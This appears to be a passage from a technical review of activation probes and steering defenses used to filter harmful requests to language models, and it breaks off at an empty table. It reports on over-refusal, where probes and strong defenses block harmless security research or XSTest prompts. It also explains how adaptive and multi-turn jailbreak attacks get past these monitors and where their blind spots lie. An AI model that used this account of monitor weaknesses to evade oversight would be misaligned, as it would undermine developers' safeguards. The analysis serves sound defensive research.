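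The k² requirement applies to reading every feature, but a safety filter needs to read only one, or perhaps a few dozen. When features were dense, the toy networks represented the most important ones in dimensions of their own. A model trained for safety might likewise represent harmfulness fairly separately from other features.

A probe also doesn't have to point along a₀. Garg and colleagues show that a probe works if it is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, even if those directions are far from perpendicular to a₀. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can be exactly perpendicular to as many as 4,095 other features and still detect a₀, provided a₀ is not a linear combination of them. Training can therefore remove interference from features that vary in the training data, but features that never appear there don't affect training, so their interference may remain.

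### Correlated features

Learned directions are not random. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that networks can place features that often occur together in similar directions, so that each helps to reconstruct the others. The paper offers this as an explanation for the clusters of related features in language models. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose overlap helps in most texts but could mislead in a text about Christmas in July.

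Correlation changes the size of the interference as well as its meaning. Suppose a safety leaflet about pesticides activates 20 features related to poisoning, each with a cosine of 0.05 with the harm direction. Together they add 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the score, as much as the harm feature would. Twenty random directions would typically add or subtract only 0.07. Filters would raise false alarms mostly on harmless text about dangerous subjects, and much more often than we would expect from random directions.

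### Combinations missing from the training data

A probe can fail on a new combination of familiar features, as in this small example based on Barin-Pacela and colleagues' set-up. Three features have unit directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and a text is harmful if feature 1 is present. Every training text contains feature 2 and either feature 1 or feature 3.

| Active features | Activation | Label | In training data |
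|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | harmful | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | harmless | yes |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) | harmful | no |

These three points form an equilateral triangle. The line that separates the two training points with the widest margin runs midway between them, so it passes through the third point. A probe with this boundary classifies the new combination no better than chance. The line x = 0 classifies all three points correctly, so a good flat boundary exists, but the training data do not determine it.

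If all three features are active, the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them, so no boundary of any shape can separate the two texts.

In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, linear probes were 83 percent accurate on withheld combinations. A method that learned the feature directions and then solved for the active features in each input reached 92 percent with up to 500 features. Given the true directions, the same kind of method reached about 97 percent even with 10,000 features. In these experiments, most of the information survived compression, but a flat boundary could not recover all of it.

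### Circles, simplices and curves

Some features need more than one direction even without interference. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. Vompa notes that a linear boundary can still separate each day from the others. But a rule that covers several points on a circle may not be linear.

Suppose a company publishes results twice a year, and its assistant must not discuss them in January or July. With the months at 30-degree steps around a unit circle, January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). At angle θ, any linear score has the form

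R cos(θ − φ) + b,

which rises and falls once per turn. It is therefore above zero on at most one unbroken arc, unless it is above zero everywhere. A plane can cut off January, or December to February, but not January and July alone. January and July also have the same midpoint as April and October, so the case has the same structure as the record that only its owner may see.

A polytope can represent this rule with one facet for each forbidden arc. The strip −0.93 ≤ x ≤ 0.93 excludes January and July and contains the other ten months. A later layer could also compute cos 2θ, which is 1 in January and July and at most 0.5 in every other month. A single plane would then separate the two forbidden months from the rest.

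Interference is a bigger problem on a circle because neighboring points are close together. February's x-coordinate is 0.87, only 0.13 below January's, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of 0.07 on each side. If 100 other features with random directions are active, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.16, and a single facet would misclassify February as January about a third of the time.

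Other shapes are easier to divide with a flat boundary. Uehara and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which categories form simplices, the family of shapes that includes triangles and tetrahedra. A plane can separate any group of a simplex's corners from the rest, just as a line can cut off any one or two corners of a triangle. If the kinds of harm were corners of a simplex, one plane could therefore separate them all from the harmless corners.

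More recent work has found that models store some quantities along curved lines or surfaces, including numbers on a helix. Shi and colleagues' survey does not establish how common this is. Curved storage is compatible with a flat safety boundary and can even make one possible. Suppose doses from 1 to 3 are safe and other doses are not. If the model stores the dose t along a straight line, one threshold cannot separate the safe doses from the unsafe ones on both sides. If it stores the dose on the curve (t, t²), the safe doses are exactly those with t² − 4t + 3 ≤ 0, which is a half-space in the coordinates t and t².

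### Whether sparse autoencoders help

People who favor flat boundaries can reply that a sparse autoencoder undoes the compression, so a boundary bent by superposition becomes flat again in the autoencoder's features. Uehara and colleagues found that two planes per category were enough in such features, which seems to fit this reply.

A standard autoencoder could plausibly help a probe by removing small interference before the probe adds the features up. It computes a linear score for each feature and sets scores below a threshold to zero, but interference large enough to pass the threshold remains. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a threshold and a nonlinear function to a linear readout does not significantly increase the number of features it can recover. Vompa concludes that standard autoencoders have much the same limits as linear probes.

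In practice, the threshold may contribute little to probing. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained probes on each feature's highest value across all the tokens in a text. The probes did equally well with values from before and after the autoencoder's nonlinear step.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using either raw activations or up to 128 autoencoder features. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, which was an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks. Including autoencoder probes as an option slightly lowered average test performance. These probes also did not help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

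They also tested eight tasks on data that differed from the training data, for example in language, and probes on raw activations generally did better than probes on autoencoder features. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the eight autoencoder features that best distinguished the training examples included one for objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the changed data by 0.024, so irrelevant features explain part of the failure.

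Results on harmful prompts are similar. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompts that were absent from training. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic autoencoder research a lower priority. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on datasets withheld from training, where probes on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for autoencoder features.

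These results are evidence against current autoencoders more than against the idea of undoing superposition. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data, the autoencoders learned substantially wrong directions, and a better method of finding the active features did not help until the directions were right. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger autoencoders may learn narrower, combined concepts as well as ones that smaller autoencoders miss. The number of planes a safety rule needs in such features may therefore depend on both the language model and the size of the autoencoder.

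Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B. Average accuracy was 95.6 percent for raw activations, 94.6 percent for a sparse autoencoder and 95.8 percent for their own method, which solves for the active features in each input. The 0.2-point gain over raw activations suggests that superposition barely lowers a linear probe's accuracy on familiar text. They could not measure the effect on unfamiliar combinations of concepts because no public natural-language benchmark withholds known combinations from training. A safety benchmark of this kind could provide training data with weapons requests framed as fiction, privacy requests framed as customer service, and harmless requests in both framings, then swap the framings in the test.

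## Whether a learned boundary holds for new requests and contexts

A boundary fitted to collected prompts is useful only if it also works on new requests. When the requests change, a probe may stop scoring harmful requests higher than harmless ones. Or it may still rank them correctly while all the scores shift, which leaves the threshold in the wrong place. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it can't detect this second problem.

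### Ranking requests and setting a threshold

Suppose harmful requests score about 6, harmless ones score about 2, and a filter blocks everything above 4. If scores for a new kind of request are all 3 points higher, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the filter also blocks harmless requests because they now score about 5. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes another failure, in which scores still rank requests correctly but no longer match probabilities, so a score of 0.9 might mean a 50 percent chance of harm.

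A filter can also have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 2 percent of harmless requests score above every harmful one and the rest score below every harmful one, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. If the developer can accept false alarms on only 1 percent of harmless requests, the threshold has to be above all the harmful scores, so the filter doesn't catch any harmful requests.

A developer can limit a probe's false alarms by setting its threshold at a score that only a small share of harmless prompts exceed, say 5 percent. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a limit holds for real users. They set thresholds on Dolly, a curated collection of ordinary instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts that people had sent to chatbots. With Llama 2, a linear probe flagged 19.8 percent of these prompts instead of the intended 5 percent.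 Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better, but the detectors then caught few attacks of some kinds, sometimes despite a high AUROC.

A threshold can also fail when two datasets are labeled under different definitions of harm. When Oldfield and colleagues applied their WildGuardMix probes to other datasets with the same threshold of 0.5, the probes caught most harmful prompts but raised many false alarms. They attribute this mainly to different rules for what counts as harmful. If two datasets label the same prompt differently, no boundary of any shape can match both labels. Curvature may have helped on one of these datasets, ToxicChat, where the polynomial probe's F1 was about 10 percent above the linear probe's. But F1 at a fixed threshold can improve just because the scores happen to be better placed relative to that threshold.

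### Probes that learn wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones came from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources.

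The probe caught between 0 and 43 percent of malicious requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, another standard collection. Accuracy on harmless prompts from Dolly fell by only 4 to 21 points. Wang and colleagues report losses of 15 to 99 points overall, although several of the drops on Dolly were smaller than 15 points. Because they measured accuracy at a fixed boundary, the results do not show how much of the failure came from the probe ranking prompts wrongly and how much from a misplaced threshold.

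Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 15 percent of the harmful instructions in AdvBench, and sentence form may explain much of this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while the harmless examples in Alpaca are mostly instructions, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe could separate these two sets by telling questions from instructions, and it would then classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless.

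Several controls tested whether the probes had learned wording instead of harm. In one, naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, did the original task with 84 to 100 percent accuracy, usually above 95 percent. A high score on this task therefore doesn't require any grasp of harm, though the probes may not have used the same cues as the classifiers.

As a more direct control, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in malicious requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it paraphrase these harmless versions to change the sentence structure as well. The table shows how often probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca wrongly flagged the harmless requests.

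| Model | Harmless content, original phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The content was harmless in both columns, so the phrasing must have caused most of the alarms. Some of the altered sentences are odd, and a probe's response to odd text is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary requests. But the probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless, naturally worded XSTest prompts, such as "How to kill a Python process".

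Using a different layer or a more flexible classifier did not fix the problem. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all failed on new data. On Gemma, logistic regression and a small neural network both had 99 percent accuracy on familiar data but recognized only about 23 to 30 percent of the altered requests as harmless.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe, the models were right on 96.5 to 100 percent of them. But asking the question changes the activations, so the answers may depend on information that the models had not computed when the probe read their activations.

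More varied training data reduces the problem but does not remove it. With 18 datasets available, the Llama 3.1 8B probes in *When Benchmarks Lie* had an AUROC of 0.996 on new prompts from datasets used in training, compared with 0.912 on withheld datasets. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so identifying the dataset was often enough to predict the label. A classifier could identify the dataset from the activations with 89 percent accuracy. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight or removing the directions that identify the dataset, did not close the gap.

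### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

In the tests so far, harmful and harmless prompts mostly concern different subjects. Schwarz instead built 450 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic in similar wording. One request might be to adapt a malicious program for an attack, and the other to analyze it during an authorized investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled them by hand. The main set has 70 pairs.

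For each of five models, Schwarz combined each request's activations into one vector, then computed a difference-in-means direction from 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca requests. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95 percent of another 100 harmful requests scored above it, then applied the same direction and threshold to the matched pairs and to a broad test of 320 further AdvBench requests and 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

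| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

The probes caught nearly all the harmful requests in the pairs, but they also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the harmless ones. At the same thresholds, they blocked at most 3 of the 250 XSTest prompts. A typical XSTest prompt only contains a dangerous word, while the harmless request in a matched pair is about a dangerous subject. A filter can therefore pass the usual test for over-refusal and still block most legitimate security research. The XSTest result also depends on the threshold, which Schwarz set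 near the lower end of the harmful scores. This may partly explain why these probes flagged so few of the prompts that Wang and colleagues' probes often flagged.

Within a pair, the harmful request usually scored higher than the harmless one, but a single threshold may not work for all pairs. Suppose the topic affects the score more than the harm does, so that the harmful and harmless scores are 3 and 2 in one pair, 5 and 4 in another, and 9 and 8 in a third. The probe ranks every pair correctly, but a threshold low enough to catch all three harmful requests also blocks two of the harmless ones. AUROC is only 0.67 in this example because it compares every harmful request with every harmless one, not just with its partner.

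Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem, because the ranking had also failed on the matched pairs. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of these pairs and tested them on others, the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 23 to 33 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Three of the five models met all the criteria Schwarz set in advance for this kind of failure. The evidence for the two Qwen models was mixed because their errors were not clearly large enough. On the other 380 pairs, which form three separate sets, AUROC was 0.165 to 0.344 lower than on the broad test.

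The pairs are synthetic, and one person labeled them. An AI judge that did not see the labels agreed with 94.2 percent of them, and leaving out disputed pairs changed the AUROCs by at most 0.023. The judge agreed that the two requests had a similar form in only 72 percent of pairs.

### Training data mattered more than curvature

To test whether a plane is too simple to separate requests on the same topic, Schwarz trained a logistic probe with a flat boundary, a support vector machine with a curved one and a small neural network on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests. With thresholds chosen by the same rule, these probes blocked only 0 to 21 percent of the harmless requests in the 70 pairs, but they caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones. The logistic probe made the same kind of errors as the other two.

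Training on matched pairs worked much better. In the three models Schwarz tested this way, probes trained on some pairs and tested on others had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995. With the threshold also chosen on the training pairs, the two error rates averaged 4 to 11 percent. These figures include logistic probes, so a flat boundary was enough. When Schwarz trained such probes on the main set and applied them to two of the other sets, AUROC was still 0.930 to 0.982.

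Broader training data and a better fitting method helped even without matched pairs. Schwarz used a separate collection of about 4,000 requests in 43 categories to compute a difference-in-means direction that corrects for correlated noise, much as discriminant analysis does. This direction ranked all 70 pairs correctly in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974. The thresholds set on that collection did not transfer well, however. This method and a related one blocked 1 harmless request in 479 on held-out requests from the collection, but 13 to 26 percent of the harmless requests in the main set. They caught 87 to 97 percent of the harmful requests in the main set.

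These results suggest that the activations contained the distinction and that a linear boundary could capture it. The original probes failed mainly because they could fit their training data without learning it. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic, and a direction that separates topics need not separate an attack from an investigation of the same attack. Das and Fioretto's general harmfulness probe similarly failed on privacy requests, while probes trained on those requests worked.

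The training data may not account for the whole improvement in this comparison, because the more successful probes also used different layers and token positions. Those probes may also have learned how the pairs were written. Schwarz trained text classifiers on matched labels using only words or short strings of characters. They reached AUROCs of about 0.955 on the 70 pairs, and activations added no measurable accuracy. When trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, the same classifiers scored only 0.535 to 0.567 on the pairs, well below the activation probes with the same training. Activations therefore seem to help most when the training data match the task poorly.

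### A new version of the same model

Developers often replace a model with a successor trained from it, and retraining every probe each time would take a lot of work. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether old probes still work by training probes on four base models and applying them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled reasoning model, made by training the base model on text from the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

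The training data were all 450 XSTest prompts, which include harmless prompts and harmful counterparts to them. For example, the counterpart to "How can I kill a Python process?" is "How can I kill a person?" Alarming words appear in both classes, so a probe cannot rely on them to tell the classes apart.

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successor models. Yet the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on kinds of XSTest prompts they had not been trained on. It changed by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another collection, OR-Bench. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

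A probe can still work after such a rotation because it measures only one component of the activation. Suppose that in the base model the unsafe mean minus the safe mean is (2, 0), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. In the successor, the difference is (2, 1). The direction has rotated by about 27 degrees, but the two groups are still 2 units apart along the first coordinate. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the probe's AUROC is 0.92 in both models.

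The old probe misses the new difference along the second coordinate. If both groups are round clouds, a probe trained on the successor would use both coordinates and reach 0.94. In general, for round clouds, an old probe at an angle θ to the new direction keeps cos θ of the available separation, which is 89 percent here. Tsatsos found that the old probes kept 88 to 98 percent in the distilled models, while this formula predicts 82 to 86 percent from the angles. This may be because the new differences lie along noisy coordinates, where they would be of little use to any probe. But the estimates are uncertain, and the formula did not consistently underestimate the old probes in the chat models.

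Distillation rotated directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", about as much as it rotated safety directions. A low cosine similarity between an old and a new direction is therefore weak evidence that a probe has stopped working.

Changing the prompts reduced the probes' performance far more than changing the model did. On the base models, AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest but 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, where a classifier using only the text scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the harmful OR-Bench prompts and 29 to 42 percent of harmless ones that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions.

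The threshold also carried over less well than the ranking. The same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of the harmless prompts that sound harmful when applied to the distilled models, although the AUROC had hardly changed. A threshold that caught 90 percent of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench. Reusing a probe therefore requires new labeled prompts to set the threshold, even if the direction can stay the same.

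### Long inputs and the probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and a few longer conversations, because training on long inputs took 22 times the resources. They then tested probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a request with a large amount of code.

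Many probes score each token and average the results, which fails badly on long inputs. Suppose a 100-token attack scores +5 per token and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. Taking the highest score instead prevents the code from diluting the attack's score but causes false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59 percent of the time.

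The best designs combine averaging with a maximum. The rolling attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network, computes a weighted average over every stretch of 10 tokens, and takes the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single odd token while still letting a short attack stand out. Another design came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score best. The table shows error rates, including those of Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the input.

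| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
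| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The rolling attention probe wasn't trained on long inputs, but it handled them nearly as well as an attention probe that was. Without that training, the ordinary attention probe missed 88 percent of long attacks even though it is nonlinear, so the main problem was how the probes combined tokens, not the shape of the boundary.

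The table is less reliable for comparing linear with nonlinear probes, because Kramár and colleagues tuned their training procedure for larger probes. On a group of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression scored about 0.95 and the best nonlinear probes about 0.98.

Taking a maximum over tokens also changes the shape of the safe set. If each token's score is linear, requiring every score to stay below the threshold imposes one half-space constraint per token. The safe set for the whole input is then a polytope in the combined space of all its activations, with one facet per token. Averaging over all tokens gives a single half-space in that space. The rolling attention probe is more complicated because of its neural network and attention weights, but it also requires every part of the input to pass.

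Attacks that unfold over several turns remained hard to detect. The rolling attention probe missed about a quarter of them, and the probes that missed few attacks also flagged most of the harmless conversations. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer attacks than most probes but raised more false alarms than most.

When setting the threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. They also tried two thresholds. The probe classifies inputs that score clearly low or clearly high, and a language model classifies those in between, where harmful and harmless requests overlap. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars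 were wide.

Google drew on these findings to deploy probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks tailored to the defense.

### How harmfulness directions change during a conversation

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied how activations change during three types of automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Crescendo escalates gradually from innocent questions, ActorAttack approaches the harmful goal through related fictional characters, and X-Teaming plans a strategy before carrying it out. For each method, they computed a difference-in-means direction between the last turns of attacks and those of harmless conversations.

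Attacks became easier to separate from harmless conversations along these directions over successive turns, most clearly in the middle and late layers. Removing the earlier turns or merging the conversation into one message generally made separation worse. The activation at a late turn therefore reflects the earlier turns as well as the latest message, which is consistent with Das and Fioretto's results on harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts.

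The directions for different attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarity. Those for Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most alike, while X-Teaming's was nearly perpendicular to both. A direction usually worked best on the method it came from and moderately well on the others, with the weakest transfer to and from X-Teaming. Husieva and Alvarez infer that the attack methods move through different parts of a broader harmfulness subspace. This would be compatible with a single flat boundary fitted to all three methods together, but they did not test such a boundary.

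Husieva and Alvarez also computed a direction between successful and failed attacks, as a rough stand-in for refusal. It was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness directions, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that multi-turn attacks succeed even though the model's activations still represent their harmfulness.

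The choice of test prompts weakens that conclusion. The training prompts were paired by topic, but the test prompts were not. The harmful test goals included building an atomic bomb, while the harmless ones included finding the entry fees for the Grand Canyon. An attack's subject becomes more obvious as it approaches its goal, so a direction that tracks dangerous topics would also separate the conversations better with each turn. Schwarz's probes did almost perfectly on contrasts this broad but blocked most of the harmless requests on dangerous topics. A stricter test would compare each attack with a legitimate conversation that reaches the same subject.

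## Whether the boundary holds against people trying to cross it

The tests in the previous section scored boundaries on collected prompts, so each kind of error counted only in proportion to how often it appeared in the collection. An adversary can search for the harmful prompts that a boundary misses, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the boundary withstands attack.

### Many attempts against a small error rate

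If each attempt gets past a filter with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent for 10 attempts, 63 percent for 100 and 99 percent for 500. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 1 percent, the chance per attempt has to be about 1 in 100,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is that low would take about 300,000 independent test attempts with no successes.

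Real attempts are not independent. A request that failed once will probably fail again, so repeating it helps less than the formula implies. But attackers learn from failures, and a filter's errors tend to cluster. A filter that misses 1 percent of test attacks may miss nearly all attacks of one unusual kind, and anyone who finds that kind can keep using it.

Random testing can also make a boundary look more secure than it is. Suppose an activation lies 5 units from a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions. A 5-unit step in a random direction typically moves it about 0.08 units toward or away from the boundary, while a 5-unit step straight toward the boundary reaches it. Attackers who can only type text cannot move activations freely, which helps the defender. To measure how much this helps, testers have to attack the defended model itself.

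### Static and adaptive attacks on the same defenses

Tran and colleagues tested SaP, which steers with a polytope, and BarrierSteer, which steers with curved barriers, against one adaptive attack that optimizes against the model while the defense is running. They kept this attack out of the training data. The table gives average attack success rates and, for the adaptive results, the standard deviation over repeated training runs.

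| Model | SaP, static | BarrierSteer, static | No defense, adaptive | SaP, adaptive | BarrierSteer, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67 ± 3% | 53 ± 23% |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70 ± 2% | 20 ± 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76 ± 5% | 1.6 ± 0.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63 ± 12% | 25 ± 2% |

The adaptive attack is stronger even without a defense. On undefended Llama 2, it succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for static attacks, so the fair comparison is between defended and undefended models under the same attack. By that measure, SaP gave no detectable protection on any of the four models. BarrierSteer cut adaptive success by 98 percent on Llama 2, 74 percent on Ministral, 60 percent on Qwen2 and 24 percent on Gemma.

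All the adaptive results from single runs are multiples of 2 percent, so each run probably used 50 attacks, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for rates near 50 percent. Differences of a few points between SaP and no defense are therefore within sampling error. SaP's results also come from a team with a competing method, BarrierSteer. The team tried seven steering strengths for BarrierSteer against the adaptive attack but reports only one setting for SaP.

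The Gemma result is weaker than it looks, because the 53 percent in the table is the lowest result across the seven strengths. The other six gave 64 to 73 percent, about the same as no defense. Yet static attacks never succeeded at six of the seven strengths, so static tests alone would have made the boundary look nearly perfect.

Qwen2 shows the same gap at the weakest correction strength, where static attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time and the adaptive attack 57 percent. Correction strong enough to bring adaptive success below 10 percent also made the model refuse most harmless XSTest prompts. The results for Llama 2 and Ministral are more encouraging, because over-refusal stayed within 2 percentage points of the undefended model's rate at the strengths in the table.

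Simpler defenses sometimes did at least as well as BarrierSteer against the adaptive attack, though they reduced the model's usefulness more. Adding a written reminder to behave responsibly cut the attack's success rate on Llama 2 to 2 percent, but the model then refused 68 percent of XSTest prompts. On Gemma, removing the difference-in-means direction between safe and unsafe activations cut the attack's success rate to 32 percent, well below BarrierSteer's best result. It also lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems from 74 to 50 percent.

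### Staying inside a set and behaving safely

At best, steering keeps every activation inside the learned set, C. This guarantees safe behavior only if every activation in C leads to safe behavior, which a mathematical proof about C can't establish.

Suppose the region C excludes 99.9 percent of the unsafe activations in a test. The remaining 0.1 percent are inside C, so even perfect enforcement would not block them. They are rare in the test, but an adversary who finds them can produce them routinely. The caps on the Assistant Axis let some unsafe activations through even without an adaptive attack.

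Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the activations in successful attacks on BarrierSteer were inside or outside C. Stronger correction could stop attacks whose activations were outside C, but only a different set would help against those inside it.

Correction strength has no effect on activations that satisfy every barrier, so testing different strengths can help show why attacks succeeded. On Gemma, increasing the strength a thousandfold did not steadily reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which suggests that the barriers accepted many of the activations that led to harmful responses. On Qwen2, stronger correction helped a great deal, so many of the failures there may have come from corrections that were too weak. The improvement may also have come from the model's frequent refusals of harmless prompts.

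Researchers have also found that models can produce harmful output while their activations stay close to those of benign behavior. The true safe and unsafe sets may therefore overlap at the monitored layer and token position, in which case no boundary of any shape can fully separate them there. If the sets are close but don't overlap, a well-placed boundary can still separate them, but small errors in its position will matter.

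Harmful and harmless exchanges that overlap at one layer can still be separable when two layers are read together. Suppose some harmful exchanges produce a signal of 2 only at layer 10, others produce it only at layer 40, and harmless exchanges produce no signal at either. If x is the signal at layer 10 and y is the signal at layer 40, the harmful cases are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the harmless case is (0, 0). A monitor on either layer alone misses one of the harmful cases, but the flat boundary x + y = 1 separates both from the harmless case.

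### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic monitors many layers in this way. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may help with. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that adds a linear probe and protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

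At each token, the probe joins the activations from every layer into one long vector and computes a linear score. During training, it averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd token rarely causes an alarm. For example, one score of +10 and fifteen scores of −2 average −1.25, while sixteen scores of +1 average +1. In use, the probe replaces the fixed window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. Each running average is still a weighted sum of activations, so the safe set for a whole exchange is again a polytope.

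The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to score that beginning as partly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens the probe scores highest. This penalizes the probe only slightly for scoring a harmless beginning as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

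The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier safeguards. None of these people's exchanges had been used in training. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe let through about 1.4 percent of attacks, and probes on fewer layers did worse. It nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 dimensions, such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

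The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The final system therefore has two stages. The probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the classifier, which reads the request and response together. The decision depends on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

The probe's false alarms do less harm in this arrangement because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged only 0.05 percent for refusal. Misses are more serious because the second classifier never checks an exchange that the probe lets through. The system still depends on a flat boundary in activation space, but the developers can place it much more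 cautiously than if every alarm caused a refusal.

### What the red-teaming results support

Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack four successive designs and offered rewards for success. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The designs protected different Claude models, and the reward rules changed during the testing.

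| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
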